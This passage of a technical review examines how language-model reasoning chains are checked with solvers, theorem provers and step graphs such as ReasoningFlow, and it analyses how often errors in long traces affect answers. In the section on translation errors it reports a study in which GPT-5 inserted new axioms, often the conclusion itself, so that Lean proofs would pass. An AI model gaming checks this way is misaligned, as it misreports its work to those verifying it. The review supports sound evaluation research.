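When the system accepts a step, its derived fact joins a growing store of conclusions that later steps can cite. GPT-4o-mini translates the premises and the explanation into SMT-LIB assertions and the derived fact into the goal, and Z3 runs the test. There are four possible outcomes:

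- The translation is malformed. The system tries again a limited number of times, then scores the step 0.
- The premises entail the derived fact, and the step scores 1.
- The premises contradict it, and the step scores 0.
- The solver can't settle it either way, and the step gets partial credit.

A second score, for the assertions themselves, is 1 if they come from the question and not from the claim under test, any added common knowledge is acceptable, and they don't contradict each other. GPT-4o-mini is also the judge here. If the weighted average of the two scores is below 0.8, or the average over the whole chain is below 0.5, the model gets the error log and rewrites the step. After two failed attempts, the system keeps the best-scoring version, so a chain can still contain steps that never passed.

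The results below are averages over eight sets of reasoning problems, including logic puzzles, science questions and tax law. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary generation, then the figure with the checks.

| Model | Right answers | Right answer and every step verified | Steps not verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 21.5% → 46.6% | 37.3% → 19.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% → 70.4% | 26.1% → 39.7% | 38.3% → 25.7% |
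| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 19.4% → 27.3% | 62.7% → 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 9.2% → 32.8% | 41.7% → 18.7% |

The increase in verified steps comes partly from the method, because the same kind of check was used to select steps and to score the finished chains. The chains would score higher even if the rewriting only made the sentences easier to translate. The gain in correct answers is better evidence, but it was small for every model in the table except GPT-4o-mini.

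A failed check is also weak evidence of bad reasoning. On ProntoQA, a set of simple synthetic logic puzzles, Gemini got 99% of the answers right in ordinary generation, but 64% of its steps went unverified. GPT-5-nano got 100% right with 11% unverified. It seems unlikely that Gemini reasoned so much worse on puzzles it almost always solved, and its phrasing may be harder for the translator to handle.

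The paper tests the two scores separately and together on the tax-law problems. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 71.0% with the second score alone and to 73.2% with the solver's verdict alone. Using both gave no further improvement. For Llama 3.1 8B, the second score alone did slightly better than the solver's verdict (64.0% against 62.5%). The solver raised the share of verified steps far more than the second score did, but much of the gain in accuracy was possible without testing whether the steps followed.

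### Checking a finished chain with a theorem prover

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) check completed chains. GPT-4o translates the question's premises, every step and the final conclusion into first-order logic in a single call. A script converts the formulas into input for Vampire, an automated theorem prover, which labels each step as provable, refutable or neither.

Unlike *LogicTrack*, this pipeline doesn't use premise links. It tests every step against the original premises, so the two handle propagated errors differently. In the faulty version of Ana's chain, the pipeline would reject both step 5 and step 7 because they contradict the question, but it wouldn't show that the error in step 7 only came from step 5. It would also pass a model that gave the correct change of 28 dollars without any working, since the question entails that answer.

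To catch such jumps, a further stage collects the provable steps that add something new and tests whether those steps alone can prove the conclusion. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the prover could eventually find the links too, by drawing an edge wherever it detects an inference.

The researchers tested 10,830 chains from ten models on three sets of logic problems. They labelled the steps in a sample of 600 chains by hand and used these labels to score the pipeline and two language-model judges. The scores are macro-F1, which here is the average of the F1 scores for provable, refutable and undecided steps.

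| Problems | Theorem prover | GPT-4o as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA-OOD | 94.3% | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| ProofWriter | 91.2% | 49.4% | 42.4% |
| FOLIO | 84.4% | 45.2% | 37.6% |

The prover's lead is large, but the comparison favored it. The judges had to label the whole chain in one response, which is the weakest way to use them. The sample also included only problems whose translations the prover could run.

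The pipeline also benefits from an answer key, which a checker used on open problems wouldn't have. If Vampire's verdict on the final conclusion disagrees with the known answer, GPT-4o translates everything again, up to three attempts in all. A match doesn't prove that the translation is good, because a bad translation can also produce the right verdict by luck.

### Supplying what the chain leaves unsaid

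*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to supply unstated knowledge. A model translates each step into SMT-LIB, and the solver Z3 tests it against everything established so far. If the step neither follows from this nor conflicts with it, the model proposes extra premises from the question, a source document or common sense, and Z3 tests the step again. VeriCoT labels a step that fails as "contradictory", "ungrounded" (no acceptable premises support it) or "untranslatable".

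In an example from Feng and colleagues, Charlie was born in 2005, and one step in the chain is that he is at most 18 in 2023. The solver needs a rule linking age to year of birth, so the model adds that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Even in this four-step example, it is easy to misjudge what the formulas imply. Feng and colleagues write that the rule would contradict the step if it had been "at most 15", but the two are consistent, because someone who is at most 18 may be 15. The solver would find the step unsupported, not contradictory.

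Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the chains and did the translating. The last column gives the pass rate when the model couldn't add premises.

| Dataset | Right answers, all chains | Chains that passed | Right answers, passing chains | Passed without added premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 3.3% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 2.9% |
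| SARA (tax law) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 0.6% |

On the puzzles, a pass is good evidence that the answer is right. On BioASQ only about 86 chains passed, so a difference of three points could easily be due to chance. On each of the three datasets, most chains failed, and most failures were for ungrounded steps. Some of these steps were real overclaiming. For example, one chain included the claim "no other eating relationships exist", which wasn't in the puzzle.

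The solver's result can also depend on the premises the model adds. One biomedical chain concluded that certain channels in cell membranes let large drug molecules through. According to a cited source, the channels pass molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, and the model added as common sense that such drugs weigh more than that. The solver reported a contradiction, which Feng and colleagues describe as a subtle flaw in the chain. But the source also included evidence that large molecules get through, so the contradiction depended on reading "up to" as a strict limit and on a premise that wasn't in the chain.

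### The translation can be wrong

Z3 and Vampire are very reliable, but they check formulas that a language model wrote. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates translations that won't run from translations that run but have the wrong meaning. The system can easily detect a translation that won't run and try again, but if the meaning is wrong, the solver returns a result for a different statement from the original.

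A wrong translation can make a flawed step pass or a sound step fail. If the pens cost 12 dollars, a step that gives the price as 15 will pass when the model writes 12 in the formula, and a step that correctly gives 12 will fail when the model writes 15. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes both errors for proofs about computer programs. There, the errors only waste time because the finished proof is checked separately, but an ordinary chain of thought has no such check.

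The measured failure rates depend mostly on how natural the language is. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the pipeline failed on about 1% of cases from ProntoQA-OOD and ProofWriter, which use simple, repetitive sentences. It failed on 31.9% of cases from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary English. On FOLIO, 96% of the translations ran, but the prover's verdict on the conclusion matched the answer key in only 71% of those. Some mismatches were due to errors in the key.

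Single sentences did better, with 88% of the FOLIO premises logically equivalent to the reference version. But a problem usually has several premises, and if errors were independent, five premises would all be correct only 54% of the time.

A program that runs without errors is only weak evidence that the translation was faithful. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems and prove the answers in Lean, a proof checker. When one model did both jobs in a single pass, 87% to 99% of its outputs compiled, and the researchers found no sign of systematic cheating. When the translation was fixed before the proof began, GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In more than half of the cases the researchers analysed, the added axiom was the conclusion itself.

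A program can catch such additions by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to find because they were in the translation from the start. In one problem it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and a language-model judge missed the change.

### What resists formal logic

Zheng and colleagues read the FOLIO failures and found several recurring problems. The translator dropped facts from sentences that contained more than one, and it gave the same phrase different names in different places, which breaks the link between two premises. It translated "either a plant or an animal" as if something could be both, despite an instruction about this. Comparisons, dates and quantities often produced formulas that weren't valid logic, as with "Airbus made more revenue than Boeing last year".

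Tentative statements are another difficulty. VeriCoT couldn't translate "there might be jurisdictional implications", and Zheng and colleagues remove sentences with words such as "possible" before checking.

Even with a perfect translation, someone must decide how much a step may take for granted. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled a set of contract questions by strict logic. In 71 cases that the original annotators had called entailments, the conclusion didn't follow without an extra assumption. For example, one clause restricts the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer might infer that any purpose not stated in the agreement is forbidden, but this assumes that the agreement states the purpose. Two annotators applying the strict definition agreed on 81% of the labels, so the line between a gap and an acceptable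 assumption isn't sharp.

On these contracts, the solver gave the right label 42% to 75% of the time, depending on which of five models translated them. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 48% of the time. All five models were more accurate when they read the formulas and gave their own verdicts, although Wang and colleagues found that they often ignored what the formulas implied. ReasonDiag's solver had the same problem when it rejected steps with unstated assumptions.

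Two methods partly guard against faulty formalization. VeryTrace has a model formalize the question before it sees the chain, so that it can't leave out a condition to make the chain look valid. This raised accuracy from 86.7% to 90.0% on AIME, a gain of one problem, and from 88.4% to 94.7% on 150 small planning tasks, but slightly lowered it on the family stories. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) translates a formula back into English, formalizes that version, and uses a solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. Among Texas traffic and wildlife rules, those that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed. The test needs no answer key, but if the model misreads a rule and then describes its misreading accurately, the rule will still pass.

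## How are the long traces of reasoning models turned into step graphs?

The checks described so far assume that every step makes a claim supported by earlier statements. This assumption suits short chains and written-up proofs, but a reasoning model's trace also contains text that makes no claim, as well as claims that the model later withdraws.

"Let me find the total first" is a plan, with nothing to verify. "That seems too high" only expresses doubt about an earlier step. A model may compute the same number twice as a check, and the two results then agree, although neither is a premise of the other. In a proof by contradiction, the model deliberately assumes something false. A checker that doesn't recognize the assumption would flag it as a local error and label the steps that follow from it as propagated errors. When a model abandons an approach, the steps on that branch can be wrong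 without affecting the answer.

In *REASONINGFLOW*, Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) annotated 30 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. Only 41.0% of the links ran from a premise to a conclusion, and the others mostly connected plans, checks and judgements. In *ReasoningFlow*, a much larger version of the same project, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that 24% to 51% of the error flags trained step-raters gave in long traces were on plans and reflections, which contain no inference that could be wrong.

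Parsing a long reasoning trace involves cutting it into steps, labelling the steps, finding the links between them and labelling the links, all of which ReasoningFlow does.

### Cutting and labelling the steps

A step in ReasoningFlow is usually one sentence. If two parts of a sentence have different functions, the parser splits them, so "The change is 28 dollars, which looks right" becomes a result and a judgement.

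When Lee and colleagues gave a language model the whole trace to split, it sometimes altered the text or returned pieces of more than 10,000 characters. They now use a script to split the trace into paragraphs first. The script splits at a blank line only if the text before it ends with a full stop and the text after it starts with a capital letter, which keeps a multi-line equation in one piece. The model then divides each paragraph into steps, and a program matches any miscopied text to the original.

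A second call labels each step of the model's own text with one of eight types, and labels the question and anything else the user supplied as Context.

| Type | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | States what to do next | "Let me find the total first." |
| Reasoning | Derives something new from earlier steps | "So the pens cost 12 dollars." |
| Reflection | Judges or reacts to an earlier step | "That seems too high." |
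| Fact | Adds outside knowledge | "A dozen is 12." |
| Restatement | Repeats the question or an earlier step | "As stated, she pays with 50 dollars." |
| Assumption | Supposes something that may be false | "Suppose she bought no notebooks." |
| Example | Gives an instance of a general idea | "For instance, 2 pens would cost 6 dollars." |
| Conclusion | Answers the question | "She gets 28 dollars in change." |

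The parser looks for conclusions in a separate pass because the model sometimes failed to label any. The 2025 version counted only the final answer as a conclusion. The 2026 version also counts the answer that ends each earlier attempt, so a trace can contain several conclusions.

### Which earlier steps does a step need?

In the 2025 version, a step's linked predecessors must include whatever its pronouns refer to and the definitions of the symbols it uses. Someone who reads only those predecessors should be able to understand the step and judge it. The 2026 version also adopts PARC's two conditions, verifiability and minimality.

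The rule can require links that aren't needed for verification. If a step reads "So it comes to 22 dollars", the two subtotals are enough to verify the sum, but the reader also needs the step that "it" refers to. In the ticket problem, where n first stood for pupils and later for buses, a step that read "5n = 15" would need a link to a definition of n. A checker following that link might notice that n had been defined in two ways.

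Long traces often repeat the same statement in several places. Lee and colleagues tell annotators to link a step to the version its wording refers to, which is usually in the same paragraph, or to the earliest version if the wording doesn't refer to a particular one.

Links can cross, and a step can have any number of predecessors. Linguists often parse texts into trees with no crossing links. Lee and colleagues would have to delete about 42.6% of the links in the 2026 graphs to turn them into such trees.

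The automatic parser makes one call per step, as in PARC's aggregative mapping. Each call combines the last two jobs by requesting all the step's incoming links and their types together. The prompt lists only the link types that the step can receive.

### Fourteen kinds of link

| Family | Link | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer | A premise | What follows from it |
| Reason | execute | A plan | The step that carries it out |
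| Reason | restate | A statement | Its repetition |
| Reason | elaborate-fact | A general fact | A more specific fact |
| Reason | exemplify | A general idea | An example of it |
| Plan | proceed | Whatever prompts a plan | The plan |
| Plan | verify | A step | A plan to check it |
| Plan | decompose | A broad plan | One part of it |
| Plan | backtrack | A plan | An alternative plan |
| Reflect | positive | A step | A reflection that approves of it |
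| Reflect | negative | A step | A reflection that rejects or doubts it |
| Reflect | uncertain | A step | A reflection that is unsure or confused |
| Validate | support | A statement | A separate derivation of the same thing |
| Validate | attack | A statement | A later step that contradicts or corrects it |

Of these, "infer" is closest to a premise link in PARC's sense. Every link goes from an earlier step to a later one, so an "attack" link goes from the statement under attack to the step that refutes it.

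A proof by contradiction therefore appears as an "attack" link from an assumption to a reasoning step. The automatic annotations contain 161 of these and 2,514 chains of assumptions, in which the model works through one case after another. Together the two patterns cover 41.9% of all assumptions. The rest serve other purposes, such as filling in a condition that the question left out.

### A short passage with a correction

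Here is an invented trace for Ana's problem, in which the model gets the cost of the pens wrong and then fixes it:

> Let me start with the pens. 4 × 3 = 15. The notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 10. So the total is 25. Wait, let me double-check the pens: 4 × 3 is 12, not 15. So the total is 22. Ana gets 28 dollars in change, which looks right.

Two of the seven sentences contain two steps each, which makes nine steps.

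| Step | Text | Type | Incoming links |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Let me start with the pens. | Planning | proceed from the question |
| b | 4 × 3 = 15. | Reasoning | infer from the question; execute from a |
| c | The notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 10. | Reasoning | infer from the question |
| d | So the total is 25. | Reasoning | infer from b and c |
| e | Wait, let me double-check the pens: | Planning | verify from b |
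| f | 4 × 3 is 12, not 15. | Reasoning | infer from the question; execute from e; attack from b |
| g | So the total is 22. | Reasoning | infer from c and f; attack from d |
| h | Ana gets 28 dollars in change, | Conclusion | infer from the question and g |
| i | which looks right. | Reflection | positive from h |

The graph has 16 links, nine of them "infer" links. If we follow those nine back from the answer, we reach g, f, c and the question but not b or d, the two wrong steps, so the answer does not depend on them. The "attack" links also show that the model has replaced these two steps.

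If the graph recorded only premise links, a perfect checker would label step b a local error and step d a propagated error, but the graph would not show that the model had corrected them. Requiring every step to pass would mean rejecting the whole trace, even though it ends with a sound derivation of the right answer.

Some of these labels are debatable. For example, step g replaces the old total without mentioning it, so another annotator might leave out the "attack" link from d.

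### People agree, but the parser is much less accurate

To find out how often such disputes arise, Lee and colleagues had four of their own team annotate 31 traces by hand, about 2,100 steps in all, with two people working separately on each trace. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.89 for step types and 0.92 for links, where annotators had to agree on both whether a link existed and its type. Many disagreements were over whether a step counted as reasoning. For example, one annotator labeled a remark about using the midpoint formula as reasoning, and the other labeled it as a plan.

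These are high scores for such a detailed scheme, but the annotators had designed it themselves, and people who know it only from the guidelines might agree less. One author had also split all the traces into steps beforehand, so the scores don't measure disagreement about where steps begin and end.

For the automatic set, five models answered 252 questions each, producing 1,260 traces with 247,700 steps in total. The questions came from AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and ArgKP (debating topics). Three of the models were reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B), and two were not. To choose a parser, Lee and colleagues tested several language models on the hand-annotated traces.

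| Annotator, compared with a human | Step types, alpha | Links, alpha | Links, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.741 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.761 | 0.604 | 0.574 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.820 | 0.607 | 0.583 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.812 | 0.677 | 0.646 |
| Another human | 0.885 | 0.919 | not given |

The best parser labels steps nearly as consistently as a person but does far worse on links. If precision and recall are about equal, its F1 of 0.646 on links means that it misses roughly a third of the human links and that roughly a third of its own links don't match a human one. Some of these mismatches are real links with the wrong type, often because the parser misjudged the type of step, so its score for finding connections alone would be higher.

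The 0.646 may also overstate how well the parser does on the automatically annotated traces. It was measured on traces that humans had already divided into steps, and the annotators' discussions of those same traces had shaped the guidelines and examples in the parser's prompt. The automatically annotated traces have an average of about 197 steps, compared with about 68 for the hand-annotated ones, so the parser has many more possible predecessors to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed repeatedly on 289 of the 1,260 traces, so Gemini 3 Flash processed those entirely.

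The paper also reports a higher score for links, 0.869, which compares the parser's output for 30 traces before and after one person corrected it. This test is easier than the first, in which a human drew the links without seeing the parser's output and the score was 0.646. When a reviewer corrects existing output, a doubtful link stays in the graph unless the reviewer objects to it, and a missing link is easy to overlook. The 0.869 therefore measures how much of the output a reader finds acceptable. Lee and colleagues expect that annotation from scratch would give a lower score.

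### Large graphs with few links per step

Graph size varied widely. QwQ-32B averaged 456 steps on the AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-32B, which isn't a reasoning model, averaged 29 on the debating topics. Steps had an average of 1.3 to 2.0 incoming links for every combination of model and dataset.

This is close to the one and a half premises per step in PARC's short chains, although ReasoningFlow also counts links to plans, checks and reflections. A graph of 456 steps would have roughly 600 to 900 links, out of more than 100,000 possible pairs. If the links are right, a checker needs only a tiny part of a long trace to judge each step.

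The reasoning models also organized their traces in similar ways. Lee and colleagues counted how often each type of link connected each ordered pair of step types, and measured how far the models' distributions diverged, where 0 means identical. The divergence was 0.083 between the two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, but only 0.010 between the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The distributions varied more with the subject of the question than with the model.

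### Trees keep the detours but lose shared premises

Other researchers use simpler structures. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, introduce LCoT2Tree, which turns a trace into a tree in five stages:

1. DeepSeek-V3 writes a sketch of the main steps in the solution.
2. A script cuts the trace into "thoughts" at cue words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".
3. DeepSeek-V3 matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch.
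4. It labels each thought by its relation to the one before: continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification.
5. A program builds the tree, with later steps of the sketch placed deeper.

If a thought starts at a deeper level than the latest node, the program attaches it to that node. Otherwise, the program goes back to the most recent node one level above the thought's starting level and begins a new branch there. A thought that covers several steps of the sketch becomes several nodes in a row.

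Ana's trace has one cue word, "Wait", so it would become two thoughts. Suppose the sketch lists the pens, the notebooks, the total and the change. The first thought covers the first three. The second returns to the pens, so it starts a new branch from the root. This branch runs from the pens to the total to the change. The tree shows that the model went back and started again. The new total depends on the notebooks but has no link to them, because each node has only one parent and the notebooks are on the old branch.

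Jiang and colleagues used the trees to predict whether a trace's answer was right, not to check its steps. Over five reasoning models, their classifier was on average 5.6 points more accurate than one that used only the trace's length. The gain was largest on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (7 to 15 points), and smallest on coding problems (under 2 points). But length is a weak baseline, and the trees also capture style. A classifier could tell from them, with 93% accuracy, whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B or Grok 3 Mini had written a trace. Good predictions therefore don't require accurate links. Jiang and colleagues also found wrong answers whose trees looked normal, where the model had misread the question or made a calculation mistake.

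*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a trace in two layers, separating its logic from the order in which the model wrote it. The first layer is a tree of partial solutions, in which each parent is a prerequisite for its children. The second records the model's path through the tree as a series of jumps, each labelled as a calculation, a verification or a backtrack.

This suits the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. With 3, 11, 11 and 12, dividing 11 by 11 leaves 1, 3 and 12. Subtracting 1 from 3 then leaves 2 and 12, which multiply to 24. Each partial solution contains everything the next one needs, so a single parent is enough. The jumps then show differences that can't be seen in the answer. On this problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went straight to the solution and stopped, Grok 3 Mini took a direct path but verified the result, and DeepSeek-R1 tried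 several paths. However, Ana's pens and notebooks don't depend on each other, and a tree can make both ancestors of the total only by putting one below the other.

Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts both layers. On 82 Game of 24 traces, its trees scored 0.943 for similarity to the reference trees and its jumps scored 0.940, where 1 is a perfect match. These traces were probably easier to parse than real ones, because they had at most 20 nodes and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written them itself from the reference graphs, with human corrections. Tree similarity also compares only shapes, and jump similarity compares only how often one kind of jump follows another, so two traces with quite different content can match perfectly.

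A harder test used real traces on MATH problems. Human reviewers judged the first extraction correct for 81% of DeepSeek-R1's traces and 80% of QwQ-32B's. With three tries per trace, at least one extraction was correct for 90% and 94% of the traces, respectively, but identifying a correct one would take a further check.

### Clustered steps that support or contradict one another

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, allow a step to have several predecessors but use larger steps and only three relations. They cut the trace at blank lines, and then DeepSeek-V3 groups neighbouring pieces into steps. Because the grouping varies from run to run, they sample several groupings and keep the one with the best score. A grouping scores higher when the pieces within each step are similar, neighbouring steps differ, and the average step length is close to a target.

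The target number of steps is the square root of the number of pieces in the trace, rounded up, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 30. A trace with 100 pieces should have about 10 steps, and one with 400 about 20. This keeps the graphs readable, but their size then depends on the formula as well as the reasoning.

Xiong and colleagues prompt DeepSeek-V3 to classify, for every pair of steps, whether the earlier one supports the later one, contradicts it or is independent of it. They repeat this until the proportions of the three answers settle, then subtract the share of "contradicts" from the share of "supports". They draw a support link if the result is at least 0.4, draw a contradiction link if it is −0.3 or lower, and otherwise treat the steps as independent. For example, if 60% of the answers are "supports" and 10% are "contradicts", the result is 0.5 and they draw a support link.

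The three relations merge kinds of link that ReasoningFlow separates. A premise, a plan and a confirming recalculation can all count as support, and so can an indirect premise, as the cost of the pens is for Ana's change. The relations still record contradictions, which is an advantage over plain premise links.

Xiong and colleagues use the graphs to compare ways of prompting. When they added worked examples with long explanations to the prompt, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 56.2% to 50.1%, and the share of steps with more than one outgoing link fell from 0.84 to 0.28. Across models and prompts, the number of links in a graph had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy. The largest model had both the densest graphs and the best scores, so this correlation doesn't show that denser reasoning causes better answers.

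### A graph of calculations only

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Input Understanding*, by contrast, keep only the mathematics. They studied why models reason worse in some languages, even when the question is in English. On medium-difficulty problems, Qwen3-4B got 53.6% right when it reasoned in English and an average of 2.0% when it reasoned in Swahili or Telugu.

Comparing traces across languages requires steps that don't depend on wording. Another model writes five English solutions to each problem, and GPT-5.4 turns each solution into a graph. Every node is an equation, a quantity or some other mathematical statement, with a list of the nodes it depends on. GPT-5.4 is prompted to ignore false starts, conclusions that are later corrected, and branches that only verify a result. Ana's trace would keep only the facts in the question and the figures 12, 10, 22 and 28.

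GPT-5.4 then compares the trace being studied with these graphs. For each node, it decides whether the trace establishes the statement, attempts it, gets it wrong or leaves it out. On the medium-difficulty problems, Qwen3-4B established 78% of the nodes in English and 12% in Swahili. In one Swahili trace, the model started with 1,000 objects and correctly placed a quarter of them, 250. It never worked out that 750 remained and took the next fraction from 250 instead.

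In a human audit of 240 cases, 97.5% of the nodes and 96.5% of the links in the reference graphs were valid. These figures are much higher than ReasoningFlow's 0.646, but the task is easier because the parser handles tidied solutions and only one kind of link. Validity also measures only precision, so a graph could leave out a necessary link and still score 100%.

The links come from the reference solutions, not from the trace under study. A trace gets credit for a link if it establishes both statements in the right order, whether or not it used one to derive the other. This method is enough to show where reasoning in Swahili fails. A checker couldn't use it to find which premises a particular step relied on, and it discards the doubts and checks that make long traces hard to follow.

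### How much depends on where the trace is cut

Ana's trace has nine steps in ReasoningFlow, two if a script cuts at "Wait", and one if it cuts at blank lines. With two steps, a checker that rejects the first would also reject the correct cost of the notebooks. With one step, the mistake and its correction are together, so no link can record that the correction replaced the mistake. Coarse cuts could hide many such corrections. Lee and colleagues counted about 19 checks of intermediate steps per trace and about 6 checks of a final answer.

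Most researchers split traces into steps at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which notes that this can break up a piece of code, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases. Splitting at cue words can work better, but the words vary between models. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) found that "therefore" was common in traces from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 families and less common in those from GPT-OSS.

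A list of cue words made for a particular model can split its traces into nearly the same steps as a language model would. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* tested such a list on 545 science traces from a small DeepSeek model. Of the resulting steps, 91.5% matched those chosen by GPT-5 Mini, and nearly all the others should have been split further.

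A rule for splitting text into steps can distort an experiment if it doesn't match the model's output. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) prompted models to put each step on its own line but split their answers at blank lines. It therefore counted some multi-step answers as a single step, and it excluded any answer with fewer than two steps. On GSM8K, this exclusion removed 14.0% of the problems for Mistral and 0.2% for Llama 3.1.

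Overall proportions seem to depend less on how a trace is divided into steps. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) labelled the kinds of thinking in 100 traces, first by paragraph and then by sentence. The number of units per trace rose from 112 to 182, but no category's share changed by more than about 6%. The number of steps, the links per step and the depth of a graph do depend on the division, so they can be compared only between graphs whose traces were divided in the same way.

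*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have done little to test which cuts are best. Where ReasoningFlow's automatic cuts differed from the human ones, the parser had split a sentence that the human left whole in 64% of cases, and the human had split one that the parser left whole in 36%. Lee and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that these differences barely change the shape of the graph, but they don't give a score for this. The only link score on automatic cuts is the 0.869 from the softer test, so it isn't known how closely a fully automatic graph would match one that a person drew from scratch.

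## Do step graphs help find the errors that matter in long traces?

A reasoning model often makes a mistake, notices it and starts again. Such a mistake affects the answer only if later steps build on it, and a step graph can show whether they do. Lee and colleagues checked which wrong steps led to an answer in their ReasoningFlow graphs of AIME and GPQA traces. They call an error *unused* if no path leads from it to an answer, *neglected* if a path leads to a right answer, and *faithful* if a path leads to a wrong one. In Ana's trace, the wrong product and the 25-dollar total that came from it are both unused.

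In traces from three reasoning models, on average 79.6% of the errors were unused, 6.0% were neglected and 14.4% were faithful. This average gives equal weight to six combinations of model and dataset, so GPT-oss-120B's 61 errors on AIME count as much as QwQ-32B's 3,398 on GPQA. Of all 8,134 errors, 82.8% were unused, 6.0% neglected and 11.2% faithful.

| Model and questions | Errors per trace | Unused | Neglected | Faithful |
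|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 4.1 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 7.2 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B, AIME | 2.0 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA | 17.2 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 14.8 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B, GPQA | 7.1 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME | 2.8 | 33.7% | 3.6% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GPQA | 2.2 | 39.0% | 23.3% | 37.7% |
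| DeepSeek-V3, AIME | 6.7 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GPQA | 2.0 | 28.9% | 11.6% | 59.5% |

The ordinary models, in the last four rows, usually built on a larger share of their errors, though DeepSeek-V3 on AIME is a clear exception. For four of the five models, neglected errors were more common on GPQA than on AIME, probably because GPQA is multiple-choice, so a model can write down the wrong structure for a molecule and still pick the right option.

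### One wrong step is a poor reason to reject a trace

Natural Program's voting rule discards a chain if the checker rejects any step. False alarms alone make this rule unworkable for long traces, and even a perfect checker would discard many right answers. QwQ made about 17 errors per GPQA trace, and only about two of them contributed to a wrong answer.

A more sensible rule would ignore any error with no path to the answer. For QwQ on GPQA, this would leave about three errors per trace, roughly a third of which had a path to a correct answer. So it is fairly reasonable to ignore an error that has no path, but finding a path is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. Someone who needs a sound derivation would still want to know about the ignored errors.

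This rule depends heavily on accurate links. If the parser misses one link on the only path from an error to the answer, a harmful error looks unused. ReasoningFlow's parser misses roughly a third of the links that people draw. Lee and colleagues inspected 30 unused errors and found that three looked unused only because of a missing link. In 12 cases the model had switched to another strategy, in 10 it had corrected the step, and in three it had rejected an assumption. The other two errors were in irrelevant facts.

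They also repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces using GPT-5.1 to draw the graphs. The share of unused errors barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share of faithful errors fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. We can be fairly confident that most errors go unused, but much less confident about how many do harm.

The error labels may also be unreliable. Gemini 3 Flash judged each reasoning step using only the question and the steps up to two links back, because sending the whole trace every time was impractical. This is close to premise-only checking, with one extra layer of premises. If a link was missing, the judge might have called a sound step unsupported.

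The researchers checked 153 flagged steps by hand and considered 61.4% clear errors, 19.0% partial errors and 19.6% not errors. Even if all the false flags were among the unused errors, and a tenth of the remaining unused errors had in fact fed an answer, about two-thirds of the genuine errors would still be unused, so the main finding would hold. But the hand check doesn't show how many errors the judge missed. The totals also probably leave out propagated errors, since QwQ's 123 errors on AIME are under 1% of its steps there.

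An "attack" link, where a reasoning model explicitly corrects an earlier step, is poor evidence that the earlier step was wrong. The judge accepted 84% of these corrections, but it had also accepted 64% of the original steps. Expressions of doubt are somewhat informative. Steps the model later approved were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps it was unsure about and 45.6% for steps it rejected.

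### Predicting that a trace will fail

Several researchers have trained classifiers on step graphs to predict whether a trace reaches the right answer. This is easier to test than finding errors, because an answer key supplies the labels. But a classifier can do well just by recognizing common features of failed traces, such as their often greater length, so length is an obvious baseline.

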